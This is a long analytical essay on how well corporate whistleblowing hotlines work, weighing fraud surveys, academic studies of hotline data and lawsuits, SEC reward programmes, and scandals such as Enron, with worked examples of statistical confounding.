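In all these figures, the accused organisation decides whether the accusation is true. It may hire outside investigators, but it chooses them, sets their task and receives their findings. It has far more to lose by confirming that its chief executive misled investors than by confirming that a warehouse worker stole stock.

Stubben, Burris and colleagues, in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, analysed more than two million internal reports at listed American companies and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on reports from people who had heard about a problem than from people who had experienced it. NAVEX's *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting* puts the difference in the chance of substantiation at 47.7%. One reason may be that secondhand reports are less likely to be self-serving, as Stubben and Welch (2019) argue in *Are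 Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* These reports may be true more often, or managers may find it easier to believe someone with no personal grievance. Either would raise the substantiation rate, so the rate alone can't show whether secondhand reports are more accurate.

An independent review of closed cases could help tell these apart. Suppose a company has upheld 440 allegations and rejected 560. An outside reviewer re-examines 100 randomly chosen rejected cases and concludes that the company should have upheld 15. That implies about 84 wrongly rejected cases in all, with a plausible range of roughly 50 to 130. If the original 440 findings were sound, the corrected substantiation rate would be about 52%. The reviewer should also test some of the upheld cases, because a company can punish an innocent employee.

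Complaints against the police in England and Wales already go through a second stage of this kind. The IOPC, the national police watchdog, describes the process in *Police complaints statistics for England and Wales*. The police force or a local policing body first decides how to handle a complaint, and a complainant who is unhappy with the result can then ask for a review. In 2024–25, the IOPC concluded that forces had appropriately handled 70% of the complaints it reviewed. Local policing bodies, which review other cases, found fault with 25% of those the police had investigated, according to Police Professional's *IOPC annual report shows five per cent rise in police complaints*.

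These rates show that an outsider with access to the file can disagree with the original decision quite often. They don't apply to all police complaints, because only dissatisfied people ask for a review, and they don't apply to companies. A company that reviewed a random sample of its cases would avoid the selection problem and would also include reporters who had given up.

People who review investigations also need standards for their own work. GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, examined how the Defense Department's inspector general checked the armed services' investigations of reprisals against whistleblowers. In about 45% of the cases closed in fiscal year 2013, the reviewers' worksheets lacked notes showing that they had thoroughly documented the investigation's flaws. A reviewer who works only from the file also can't know how a witness would have answered a question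 the first investigator never asked.

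## What fraud surveys show when they credit tips

In fraud surveys, investigators report what first exposed each fraud, so the results include frauds discovered without a tip, which a company's hotline records can't show. In ACFE's 2026 study of 2,402 frauds, tips first exposed 43%, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for managers' reviews. Tips have been the most common way frauds were first detected in every edition since the first in 1996.

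Tips can come from people outside the company and through channels other than a hotline. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and employees gave 55% of the tips, so employees exposed about 24% of the frauds. Customers gave 21% of the tips and suppliers 11%. Another 14% were anonymous, and if employees gave all of those, their share of the frauds would rise to at most 30%. Some employees told a supervisor instead of using a hotline, so the share they exposed through a hotline must be lower still.

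The study also covers only what ACFE calls occupational fraud, which people commit against their employer. Nine in ten cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's property, and 6% involved false financial statements. The supervisor who altered test results to get a faulty batch past inspection would probably not count, because the deception benefited the company and harmed its customers.

### How a fraud gets into the survey

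Certified fraud examiners answered the survey online between July and September 2025. Each described the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. A case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. Among the respondents, 59% worked in-house for one employer, 22% for firms that investigate for clients, and 17% in law enforcement.

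The survey can include only frauds that someone detected. It therefore leaves out a hotline's worst failures, the cases in which employees knew about a fraud but kept quiet and no auditor found it.

The surveys also leave out tips that never led to a completed investigation, such as when a supervisor suppressed a concern or an investigator closed a case for lack of information. The need to identify a culprit probably favours tips as well, because someone who reports a theft can often name the thief, while a stock count may show only that goods are missing.

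Because the survey asks examiners for their largest case, it may well undercount what monitoring catches. Frauds exposed by surveillance or monitoring had typically lasted six months, compared with 12 months for those exposed by tips. Catching frauds early keeps them small. Those that ended within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years. An examiner with several cases to choose from will therefore describe a bigger one that went on for longer, and 29% of the examiners had investigated more than 20 cases in two years.

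Companies that employ an examiner are also unusual in having someone to whom staff can send a tip, and 73% of the organisations in the study had a hotline. At a company without an examiner, a manager who finds a fraud during a routine review may dismiss the culprit without any examiner hearing of it.

The result also depends on where the examiners work. Tips exposed 36% of frauds in the United States and Canada and 54% in Latin America and the Caribbean. If more examiners from Latin America had answered the survey, the worldwide figure would have been higher, even if no company had changed its hotline.

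### A share of detected frauds says little about silence

Even a perfect sample of detected frauds would leave a more basic problem. The share that ACFE reports is

Tip share = frauds first exposed by a tip ÷ frauds exposed by any method

Frauds that stay hidden appear in neither number. The table shows three invented industries, each with 1,000 frauds.

| | Industry A | Industry B | Industry B with worse audits |
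|---|---|---|---|
| First exposed by a tip | 344 | 43 | 43 |
| First exposed in another way | 456 | 57 | 29 |
| Never exposed | 200 | 900 | 928 |
| Tip share of exposed frauds | 43% | 43% | 60% |
| Chance that a tip exposes a given fraud | 34% | 4% | 4% |

Tips account for the same share of detected frauds in industries A and B, although a fraud in A is eight times as likely to be detected through a tip. When B's audits get worse, the share from tips rises to 60%, but its employees report no more than before and more frauds go undetected. A compliance officer who took the rise as a sign of a better speak-up culture would be wrong, because it came from worse audits.

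Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit did, but that figure doesn't measure whether people report most of the frauds they notice or very few.

### Companies with and without a hotline

ACFE also compares organisations that had a hotline when the fraud took place with those that did not. The median loss was $100,000 with a hotline and $150,000 without one, and the median fraud lasted 12 months with a hotline and 17 months without. (A separate chart in the same study gives 11 months with a hotline.) The comparison therefore doesn't count hotlines that companies set up in response to the fraud, which would have made it harder to separate cause from effect.

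The difference looks less impressive given that all 18 controls ACFE studied were associated with a lower median loss.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference in loss | Median duration with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% | 10 and 18 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 12 and 18 months |
| Employee support programme | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% | 12 and 12 months |
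| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% | 12 and 17 months |
| External audit of the accounts | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% | 12 and 15 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% | 8 and 12 months |

It is hard to believe that writing a code of conduct halves the cost of fraud. Employee support programmes might remove some people's motive to steal, but they were associated with a slightly larger difference in losses than hotlines were. If each of the 18 controls independently cut losses by its own percentage, a company with all of them would reduce a $150,000 fraud to about $27.

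The likely explanation is confounding, because well-run organisations tend to have many controls at once and each control gets credit for the effects of the rest. ACFE mostly describes controls as "associated with" lower losses and quicker detection, but in one place it says having a control reduced losses by more than a third on average, which this kind of comparison can't establish.

Size is part of the confounding. Only 24% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones, the widest gap for any of the 18 controls. On these figures, about 60% of the organisations without a hotline were small, compared with only about 7% of those with one, so the comparison is largely between small and large organisations. Size alone can't account for a $50,000 difference, because median losses varied only from $100,000 to $126,000 across the size groups. But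 small organisations were also less likely to have other safeguards: only 38% had an internal audit department and 25% trained staff to recognise fraud, compared with 92% and 77% of larger ones.

A hotline could also lower the median loss without reducing the loss from any fraud. Suppose a company without a hotline finds three frauds, of $100,000, $150,000 and $400,000, so the median is $150,000. It then sets up a hotline and learns of two more, of $20,000 and $30,000, that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The median falls to $100,000, although the first three frauds cost the same as before. The hotline has been useful, but it hasn't cut losses by a third. Asking examiners for their largest case reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because 41% of them had investigated no more than five cases.

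Successful employee tips were only about 1.2 times as common where employers offered fraud training, although ACFE's study says employees there were more than twice as likely to submit one. The study bases its claim on the fact that 71% of employees who gave tips worked for such employers and 29% did not. But 67% of all the organisations offered the training, so most tips would have come from them even if training made no difference. Adjusting for this gives the lower figure ((71 ÷ 67) ÷ (29 ÷ 33)).

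The pattern across regions fits the case for hotlines better. In the United States and Canada, 66% of organisations had a hotline and tips exposed 36% of frauds. In four regions where between 78% and 84% had one (Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, Southern Asia, and Eastern Europe with Western and Central Asia), tips exposed between 50% and 54%. Hotlines may explain some of the difference, but so may corruption, which featured in 57% to 67% of cases in those regions and only 33% in the United States and Canada. A bribe can be hard to find in the accounts, and it often leaves a rival bidder with a reason to complain, so more corruption could raise the tip share even if hotlines had no effect.

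### Frauds by executives

The typical fraud by an executive caused a loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for one by staff below management. The executives' frauds caused larger losses partly because they lasted longer (23 months, compared with eight), but they also took more each month (about $20,700, compared with $6,300).

If executives' frauds had also ended after eight months, at the same monthly rate, the typical loss would have been about $165,000 instead of $475,000. This estimate is rough because few frauds grow steadily, but it shows how much money an early report about an executive could save. Whether a hotline would produce such a report is less clear, because the comparison between companies with and without hotlines combines frauds at every level. Junior staff and managers committed most of those frauds, and they had less power than executives over an investigation.

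Owners and executives also faced milder consequences when they were caught. Employers dismissed 52% of them, compared with 75% of ordinary employees. They imposed no punishment on 12% of owners and executives and 2% of ordinary employees, although every investigation had finished and identified a culprit. Some of those who went unpunished were presumably owners, whom nobody could dismiss.

### Who exposed frauds at large American companies

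Most of the frauds in ACFE's study were committed against the employer. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) covers 216 cases from 1996 to 2004 in which American companies with more than $750 million in assets allegedly misled their own investors. The sample came from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that courts dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million. The researchers found about 800 news articles on each case and used them to work out who had started the events that exposed the fraud. They credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, whom the press usually calls the Enron whistleblower.

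In 64 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or during a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
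| The SEC | 7% |

Employees lead this list, but 17% of 152 is about 26 cases, or 12% of the full 216. That is half the 24% in ACFE's data. The samples differ too much to say why, though one reason may be that employees who see a colleague stealing can expect their managers to welcome a report. When the managers themselves are misleading investors, an internal report goes to people who have a strong reason to suppress it.

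The study provides almost no evidence of how well internal hotlines work, because a fraud that a hotline stopped early would not have led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore leave the 64 internal cases out of most of their analysis. They may also have given employees too little credit, since they would credit the media for a fraud revealed by a newspaper's secret source inside the company.

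The paper's figures show how a detection share can mislead. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the employees' share of detected frauds fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues inferred that the Act's protections had not encouraged more employees to come forward. (The fall from 21% to 16% that strategy+business cites probably comes from an earlier draft.) But over the same period the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which necessarily reduced the combined share of everyone else. Among frauds not exposed by auditors, the employees' share fell only from 19% to 17%. Only about 38 of the cases came after the Act, so two more employee whistleblowers would have brought the employees' overall share back to about 18%. The decline is therefore no evidence that hotlines failed, and a rise would have been poor evidence that they worked.

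Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Health-care companies often bill the government, so their staff can sue for a reward under the False Claims Act. The difference persisted after adjusting for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry. Weak lawsuits were no more common in health care, which suggests that the rewards had not encouraged many false claims.

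The health-care figure appears to rest on about seven of 17 cases, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, unless health-care staff are much better informed than employees in other industries, the result suggests that many of those other employees knew of frauds and stayed silent. A company can't learn what they know through auditing alone. But the reward was for going to the government, so the result isn't direct evidence that internal channels work.

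### How much fraud employees expose

We can't calculate employees' chance of exposing a given fraud from their share of detected frauds without knowing how many frauds stay hidden. Dyck and colleagues later estimated from a study of Arthur Andersen's former clients that about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If employees exposed 12% of those, they were the first to expose about 4% of all frauds at large listed companies.

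That figure is rough because the estimated chance of detection ranged from 0.29, for frauds that auditors exposed, to 0.52, for those that led to SEC enforcement action. The estimate was 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits, the kind of case in the earlier study, and using it would raise the employees' figure to about 6%. All these figures are too high if the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients missed some frauds.

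The estimate is also based on few cases. The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, and its narrowest measure of fraud included only 21 cases. But a second test supports the method. Between 2004 and 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, exposed fraud was not significantly more common among the former clients than among the others. If Andersen had simply attracted dishonest companies, the difference would probably have lasted longer.

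The 4% and 6% figures both exclude frauds that an internal report stopped before they reached investors. Nobody has counted these cases, which are a hotline's best results.

These studies are good evidence that employees know about frauds that auditors and regulators miss. Employees were a leading source of information in two very different samples, thefts that examiners described and public scandals that researchers reconstructed from the news. A company that gives employees no way to report what they know loses one of its best sources of information. But the data don't establish that a hotline cuts losses by a third, because the same method would imply that a code of conduct cuts them by half. The true effect of a hotline could be larger than a third, smaller, or zero.

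A company could learn more from its own audits than from either study. Suppose it audits departments chosen at random and finds 40 frauds, ten of which employees had already reported. If the auditors were as likely to find an unreported fraud as a reported one, the company can estimate that employees report about a quarter of frauds, with a plausible range from 13% to 41%. The auditors would have to work without seeing the hotline's records, or they would look hardest where somebody had already complained. They could also ask people in the departments with the 30 unreported frauds whether they had known, which would help separate frauds nobody noticed from those somebody noticed but didn't report.

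## Whether companies with more internal reports face fewer lawsuits and fines

Fraud surveys start with frauds that somebody caught. Researchers can also judge hotlines by measuring how much a company's staff report and what happens to the company later. Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University did this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (*Journal of Accounting Research*, 2020), using nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies that used NAVEX's hotline software. Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller.

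Many executives would expect companies with more internal reports to face more lawsuits and fines. Stubben and Welch (2018), writing in *Harvard Business Review*, describe leadership teams whose stated goal was to receive no reports. If reports prevent lawsuits, pursuing that goal makes lawsuits more likely. But if well-run companies simply tend to receive more reports, encouraging more reports might achieve nothing.

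### What the researchers measured

The records run from 2004 to 2017. NAVEX gave the researchers coded information about each report, such as its subject and outcome, but no names and none of the text that reporters had written. NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018), the vendor's own account of an early draft, lists three measures of how actively a company used its system:

- the number of reports per employee;
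- the share of the form's fields that the reporter filled in; and
- the average number of times that managers opened a case file.

Between 2004 and 2016, reports per 1,000 employees rose from 5.8 to 15.7, and the share of fields filled in rose from 22% to 46%. Managers opened a typical file about 11 times before closing it, and that number hardly changed. Reporting rates varied widely by industry, with utilities receiving 26 reports per 1,000 employees and computer companies fewer than six.

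Utilities and computer companies also attract different lawsuits, so a raw comparison of busy and quiet hotlines would say little. A regression tries to compare companies that are alike in every way the researchers could measure. In simplified form:

Later lawsuits = a + b × hotline use this year + c × company size + d × other controls + unexplained remainder

The number b is the difference in later lawsuits that goes with one more unit of hotline use, among companies with the same size and other controls. A positive b would suggest that reports are mainly a symptom of trouble, while a negative b would fit the idea that they help prevent it. The controls are factors that affect a company's risk of being sued, including size, because large companies face more lawsuits and pay bigger settlements. The researchers ran the same kind of analysis on fines, using data from Good Jobs First, a non-profit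 research group.

The researchers compared hotline use in one year with lawsuits in the next year and over the next three. The delay helps rule out the reverse effect, in which a wave of lawsuits changes how much staff report. It helps less if some of the lawsuits pending in the later years began before the reports came in. It also doesn't account for lasting differences between companies, since a company with careful managers in 2010 probably still had them in 2013.

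### How large the differences are

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which the researchers summarize their 2018 draft, compares companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation.

| Outcome, for one standard deviation more hotline use | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
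| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

"Material" lawsuits are those large enough to matter to investors. The published version adds that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines.

A standard deviation measures how widely companies are spread around the average. If hotline use followed a bell curve, a rise of one standard deviation would take a company from the middle of the range to above 84% of the others. This large increase in reporting is associated with a modest drop in lawsuits. A company that expected ten lawsuits over three years would instead expect 9.3. If it expected to pay $10 million in settlements, that figure would fall to about $8 million.

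Settlements fall by more than lawsuits do, which implies that the average lawsuit also costs roughly 15% less (0.796 ÷ 0.931 = 0.855). This could be because companies with busy hotlines catch problems before the damage grows, or because they have better lawyers.

The gap in lawsuits also widens with time. It is 3.9% in the first year and 6.9% over all three years, which implies about 8.4% across the second and third if companies faced about as many lawsuits each year. This fits the early-repair explanation, since a problem fixed today might otherwise have taken years to reach a court. A fixed difference in management quality would more naturally produce the same gap every year, though a company with improving management could also show a widening gap.

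The decimals are not very reliable. The draft covered just over 900 companies, fewer than the published paper, and Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives slightly different one-year figures of 3.8% and 9.1%. A more serious problem is that the vendor reports that companies with "higher" hotline use had 6.9% fewer lawsuits without saying how much higher, so a compliance officer could easily expect that result from a handful of extra reports.

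### Why more reports might mean less trouble

The researchers' explanation is that all large companies have problems, and the number of reports mostly reflects how willing staff are to mention them. Managers who hear about a problem early can discipline a harasser or correct the accounts before anyone sues. The rival view is that companies with more reports have more wrongdoing. That seems to be true of reports to outsiders. Stubben and Welch cite earlier research in which companies with more external whistleblowing later faced more lawsuits and performed worse.

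One of their tests used complaints to the federal agency that handles retaliation cases under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies with busy hotlines did not have more of these complaints, as would be expected if busy hotlines were a sign of widespread wrongdoing. But more wrongdoing could have led to more complaints while early repairs prevented some, leaving no overall difference. These complaints are also a narrow measure of trouble, because they are uncommon and come from people who say their employer punished them.

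How managers handled the reports provides more direct evidence. NAVEX Global says that companies whose managers paid more attention to reports, for example by opening the files more often, had even fewer lawsuits. According to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*, managers opened reports about accounting, retaliation or managers' own involvement more often than personnel complaints. Frequent opening could therefore be a sign of serious trouble, which should lead to more lawsuits. The lower number of lawsuits is some evidence that fixing problems early helps, although diligent managers probably prevent lawsuits in other ways too.

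Stubben and Welch's second study, on secondhand reports, found that companies with more of these reports also had fewer lawsuits and fines. Managers were more likely to uphold and act on secondhand reports than firsthand ones. We would expect this pattern if acting on reports was what reduced legal trouble.

Welch and Stubben (2020) say in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* that, in the same study, reports with only a few details were particularly useful in avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told the researchers that some people leave a brief message to find out whether anyone will come and talk to them. That is believable, but the finding about brief reports fits poorly with the first result, because the study had treated a fully completed form as a sign of a healthy system. If brief reports are more useful, a company could score higher on "active use" while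 receiving less valuable information.

### Equal reports with different causes

Even an accurate count of reports can't show why one company receives more than another. The table gives three invented pairs of companies. In each pair, one receives 30 reports a year and the other receives 10.

| What differs within the pair | Incidents | Share that staff report | Reports | Fixed because of a report | Chance that an unfixed incident leads to a lawsuit | Lawsuits |
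|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to report | 100 | 30% | 30 | 24 | 5% | 3.8 |
| | 100 | 10% | 10 | 8 | 5% | 4.6 |
| Amount of wrongdoing | 150 | 20% | 30 | 24 | 5% | 6.3 |
| | 50 | 20% | 10 | 8 | 5% | 2.1 |
| Willingness to report and skill at avoiding lawsuits | 100 | 30% | 30 | 0 | 3.8% | 3.8 |
| | 100 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 4.6% | 4.6 |

If two companies differ only in how willing their employees are to report wrongdoing, the hotline with more reports prevents more lawsuits. But if they differ only in how much wrongdoing occurs, the company with more reports faces three times as many lawsuits, even though managers at both companies fix the same share of the problems reported to them.

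Companies in the study with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, so differences in the amount of wrongdoing are unlikely to be the main reason report volumes differ. This result is enough to show that zero reports is a bad target.

But we can't tell the first pair from the last by counting reports and lawsuits, because the counts are the same in both. In the last pair, managers ignore every report, so the hotline prevents nothing. The company with more reports has fewer lawsuits only because it settles disputes more skilfully.

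Companies with more wrongdoing can also receive fewer internal reports. In *Whistleblowing*, a survey of the research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) describe Kaptein's finding that employees become less willing to report internally as they see unethical behaviour more often. Suppose staff report 10% of 150 incidents at a bad company and 40% of 50 incidents at a good one. The bad company receives fewer reports, 15 compared with 20, and will probably face more lawsuits, whether or not either company acts on its reports.

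### Are better-run companies the explanation?

The researchers' results suggest that busy hotlines tend to belong to companies with other strengths. Companies that used their hotlines more were older and more profitable. Those that used them less were growing faster, gave shareholders less power over managers, and showed more signs of adjusting their accounts to improve reported profits. Several of these patterns are also encouraging, as CLS Blue Sky Blog says.

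Welch appears to accept part of this point in Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right*, which quotes the remark that larger and more profitable firms "have more resources to throw at better governance". NAVEX Global also concedes that well-run companies may simply encourage more reporting.

A hidden difference in management would not have to be very large to produce the whole result. If we measure hotline use and management quality in standard deviations, then approximately:

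Apparent effect of reports = true effect of reports + (effect of management on lawsuits × correlation between management and reports)

Suppose reports have no effect on lawsuits, but a one-standard-deviation improvement in the part of management that the controls miss cuts lawsuits by 17%. If the correlation between that part of management and reports is 0.4, reports will appear to cut lawsuits by 6.8% (17% × 0.4), almost exactly the three-year figure.

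The researchers respond that the link remains after they apply their controls and that the other tests also support it. This makes it less likely that better management explains the whole result, but doesn't rule it out.

A better test would change the number of reports without changing the managers. *The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data* (Welch and Penman, 2021) notes that calling the system a "help line" brings in more reports, although managers uphold a smaller share of them. A company could use that name at randomly chosen sites and compare their later lawsuits and fines with those at its other sites.

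The company would need a great many sites to detect an effect on lawsuits. Suppose the new name raised reporting by one standard deviation, and each site would otherwise face one lawsuit in three years. The company would then need roughly 3,200 sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.9% reduction in lawsuits. It could learn more from frequent events, such as repeat offences, or from how long problems last before someone stops them.

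The "help line" result also shows a risk for boards that treat the number of reports as a target. Managers can increase that number by renaming the hotline, whether or not staff have become more willing to report serious wrongdoing.

### Companies that already had a hotline

Every company in the study was a NAVEX customer, so the researchers could compare heavy hotline use only with light use, not with having no hotline. The 6.9% figure is therefore of little help to a charity deciding whether to buy its first hotline.

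Comparing companies by how much they used their internal reporting systems was still sensible, because Sarbanes-Oxley requires every listed company to have a complaints procedure and few lack one altogether. The researchers also wanted to know whether companies had these systems only on paper. However, Audit Analytics counted 244 companies that disclosed a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline as a material weakness between 2008 and about 2019. They might make an interesting comparison group, though a company with that weakness usually has other weaknesses too.

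The study also doesn't support the vendor's advice that more reporting is "always better". An average relationship across 1,000 companies doesn't show that the benefit continues at every level of reporting. If investigators can handle 200 cases a year, another 200 may delay the serious ones. Welch and Penman leave open whether there is a limit to how many reports are useful and whether the quality of information changes as volume rises.

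### Personnel complaints and legal risk

Personnel matters made up 54.9% of the reports. Accounting made up 0.7%, or about 14,000 reports, which is around 14 per company over as many as 14 years. With so few accounting reports, complaints about harassment, discrimination and pay could explain the entire link between total report volume and lawsuits.

Personnel reports would still be worth having, because they could prevent some lawsuits. The lawsuits in the study ranged from sexual harassment claims to accounting allegations and suits under the False Claims Act.

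Someone who wants to know whether a hotline catches fraud, or a faulty batch of medical devices, needs evidence that matches each type of report to the same type of lawsuit. It would be convincing if accounting reports went with fewer accounting lawsuits but had little connection with injury claims. If they went with fewer lawsuits of every kind, good general management would be a more likely explanation than the hotline.

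### A vendor's data

NAVEX Global, which gains from a study that favours hotlines, says that the researchers asked for the data uninvited and that neither they nor George Washington University received any payment. The figures on fines came from Good Jobs First, and NAVEX did not control them. Welch also replies, fairly, that court cases and news stories mostly record the failures of whistleblowing, so studying its successes requires private records from a company or vendor.

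The main drawback of relying on a vendor is that outsiders can't rerun the analysis without the vendor's permission. The researchers also could not read the reports, so they could not judge for themselves how serious the problems were.

Marketing distorts the findings more than any fault in the data does. *Strength in Numbers* says that companies with more internal reporting had fewer external whistleblower complaints, but the researchers say only that they found no association between the two. *Strength in Numbers* also describes a database of more than three million reports from about 5,000 public companies, far more than appear in the published study.

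Later papers have extended the work but used much the same records. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) covers two million reports from 2004 to 2017. It explains that managers thought people who passed on secondhand information were trying to help and had checked it first. Stubben and colleagues supported this with experiments, which are stronger evidence about how managers judge a report. But the article doesn't independently test whether more reports lead to fewer lawsuits, and because its records end in 2017, it can't show whether the pattern has lasted.

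### Fewer fines or fewer leaks?

A company pays a fine only if a regulator learns about the violation. Roughly:

Expected fines = number of violations × chance that a regulator finds out × average fine

An internal hotline could reduce the number of violations by helping managers stop them. It could also reduce the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit or fine, if employees who would have gone to a regulator tell the company instead and the company keeps the matter quiet. The company pays less either way, but customers and neighbours are safer only if there are fewer violations.

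The researchers' best answer to this objection is that they found no link between internal reports and external complaints. If busy hotlines were diverting people from regulators, companies with busy hotlines should have had fewer external complaints. The vendor claims that these companies did have fewer and presents this as a benefit, but if true, it would strengthen the objection.

The answer is incomplete because the test covers only retaliation complaints under one law, not confidential tips to the SEC or complaints about pollution, unsafe products or workplace hazards. Fines and lawsuits may also have fallen partly because companies discouraged external reports in other ways. Bigus and Momsen cite research in which companies that granted more stock options to ordinary employees had less external whistleblowing, perhaps because those employees would lose money if the share price fell.

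To settle the matter, a researcher would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on anyone reporting it. Hospital admissions after workplace accidents, random product tests or air samples near a factory would be better measures than fines.

### Rewards for going to the regulator

Studies of external whistleblowing often have stronger designs, because laws change at different times in different places. Berger and Lee examined whether the SEC's reward programme, which took effect in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, deterred accounting fraud. But the programme covered all listed American companies at almost the same time, so Berger and Lee had no obvious group of unaffected companies for comparison.

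State laws offered a partial substitute. Some states have their own versions of the False Claims Act, which offer whistleblowers similar rewards. If a state pension fund owns shares in a company that lies about its accounts, the state loses money, so the lie may count as fraud against it. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws broad enough to cover this. Another 11 states had laws that covered only fraud against Medicaid, the public health programme, and 22 had none.

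Companies whose shares belonged to pension funds in the 17 states or the District already faced a threat from paid whistleblowers. For other companies, the threat was new in 2011. Berger and Lee compared the change in the two groups:

Effect = change at newly exposed companies − change at companies already exposed

For example, if the estimated risk of fraud fell by 22% at newly exposed companies and by 5% at the others, the effect would be a fall of 17% of the starting level. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recovering economy, would cancel out.

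Depending on the statistical model, the actual fall was between 12% and 22%. In a separate test of the state laws, the risk fell by 11.5% after companies became exposed to one. It fell further where whistleblowers stood to gain more money, which makes it harder to attribute the result to something else that happened at the same time.

The measure of fraud was the F-score, which uses a company's published accounts to estimate how likely it is that someone manipulated them. The F-score doesn't depend on a regulator catching anyone, so fewer leaks wouldn't by themselves lower it. But it predicts fraud rather than counting it, and managers could lower it by making their accounts look more ordinary while they kept cheating. The comparison also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, but companies that pension funds choose to own may have recovered from the financial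 crisis differently from the rest.

Berger and Lee combine the middle of their range, 17%, with a draft estimate by Dyck and colleagues that 11.2% of large listed companies commit fraud. This implies that the programme prevented fraud at about 1.9% of such companies. Using the later estimate of about 10% would lower this to 1.7%.

*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports a similar effect on how companies presented their accounts. Together with the studies of unemployment benefits and protection from dismissal, it makes a good case that companies behave better when employees can safely or profitably report them to someone with power over the company. This is much stronger causal evidence than the link between hotline volume and lawsuits, but it concerns a different kind of channel. Internal investigators usually lack the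 SEC's power to impose penalties that the chief executive cannot cancel.

Internal and external reporting may still support each other. Berger and Lee argue that the threat of an external report gives managers a reason to look for fraud and correct it before a whistleblower goes to the regulator. A hotline is one way to find that fraud. If they are right, an internal hotline is valuable partly because employees can report externally if the company does nothing.

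External rewards also have drawbacks, which Berger and Lee did not assess. Bigus and Momsen cite a count of 770 external reports of financial misconduct at listed American companies between 2004 and 2014, of which 237 (31%) were substantiated. Unfounded claims can weaken deterrence as well as waste time. In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), protecting whistleblowers led to more reports, but meritless claims made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which reduced the benefit.

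Large rewards might even harm communication inside the company. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to the authorities. If the reward for reporting is too high, the manager may keep quiet, and the defect remains. This result is theoretical and depends on the manager learning of the defect first.

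*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* notes that accounting reports made up a smaller share of internal hotline reports after Dodd-Frank introduced whistleblower rewards in 2010. Employees may have taken their evidence to the SEC instead. But total reports per employee nearly tripled between 2004 and 2016, so accounting's share could have fallen by more than half over that period without a drop in accounting reports per employee.

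## How internal warnings failed in known corporate scandals

Six well-known cases show what happens when a report threatens the people who run a company, something that averages across a thousand companies can't capture. In each case, a warning reached somebody with the authority to act on it, so the process failed after that point.

| Company | Subject of the warning | First recipient | What went wrong | Who forced the issue |
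|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Hidden losses | Chairman | Conflicted lawyers ran a narrow review | Investors, the press and the SEC |
| Danske Bank | Suspicious customers in Estonia | An executive and three departments | Executives cancelled an outside inquiry | Foreign banks, the Estonian regulator and later the press |
| Wells Fargo | Accounts that customers had not requested | Ethics line, managers and investigators | Managers kept the totals from the board | The press and the Los Angeles city attorney |
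| Barclays | A senior recruit and the chief executive's role | Board, then compliance | The chief executive tried to unmask the writer | Another internal report |
| Wirecard | Forged transactions | A company lawyer | An executive took over the inquiry, and the lawyer lost his job | The press |
| Theranos | Unreliable blood tests | Founder, president and one director | The recipients were implicated or could not judge the claim | The press and federal inspectors |

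### Reviews that missed the problem

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, sent an unsigned letter to its chairman, Kenneth Lay. The letter warned that Enron might collapse in accounting scandals because it had used partnerships backed by its own shares to keep losses out of its accounts. Watkins soon identified herself and met Lay. She advised against using Vinson & Elkins, Enron's regular law firm, because it had worked on some of the deals.

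Enron hired the firm anyway, on the understanding that it would not second-guess the accounting Watkins had questioned, which Arthur Andersen had approved. In mid-October the lawyers advised that the facts did not call for a wider investigation. A day later Enron announced about $1 billion in charges, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

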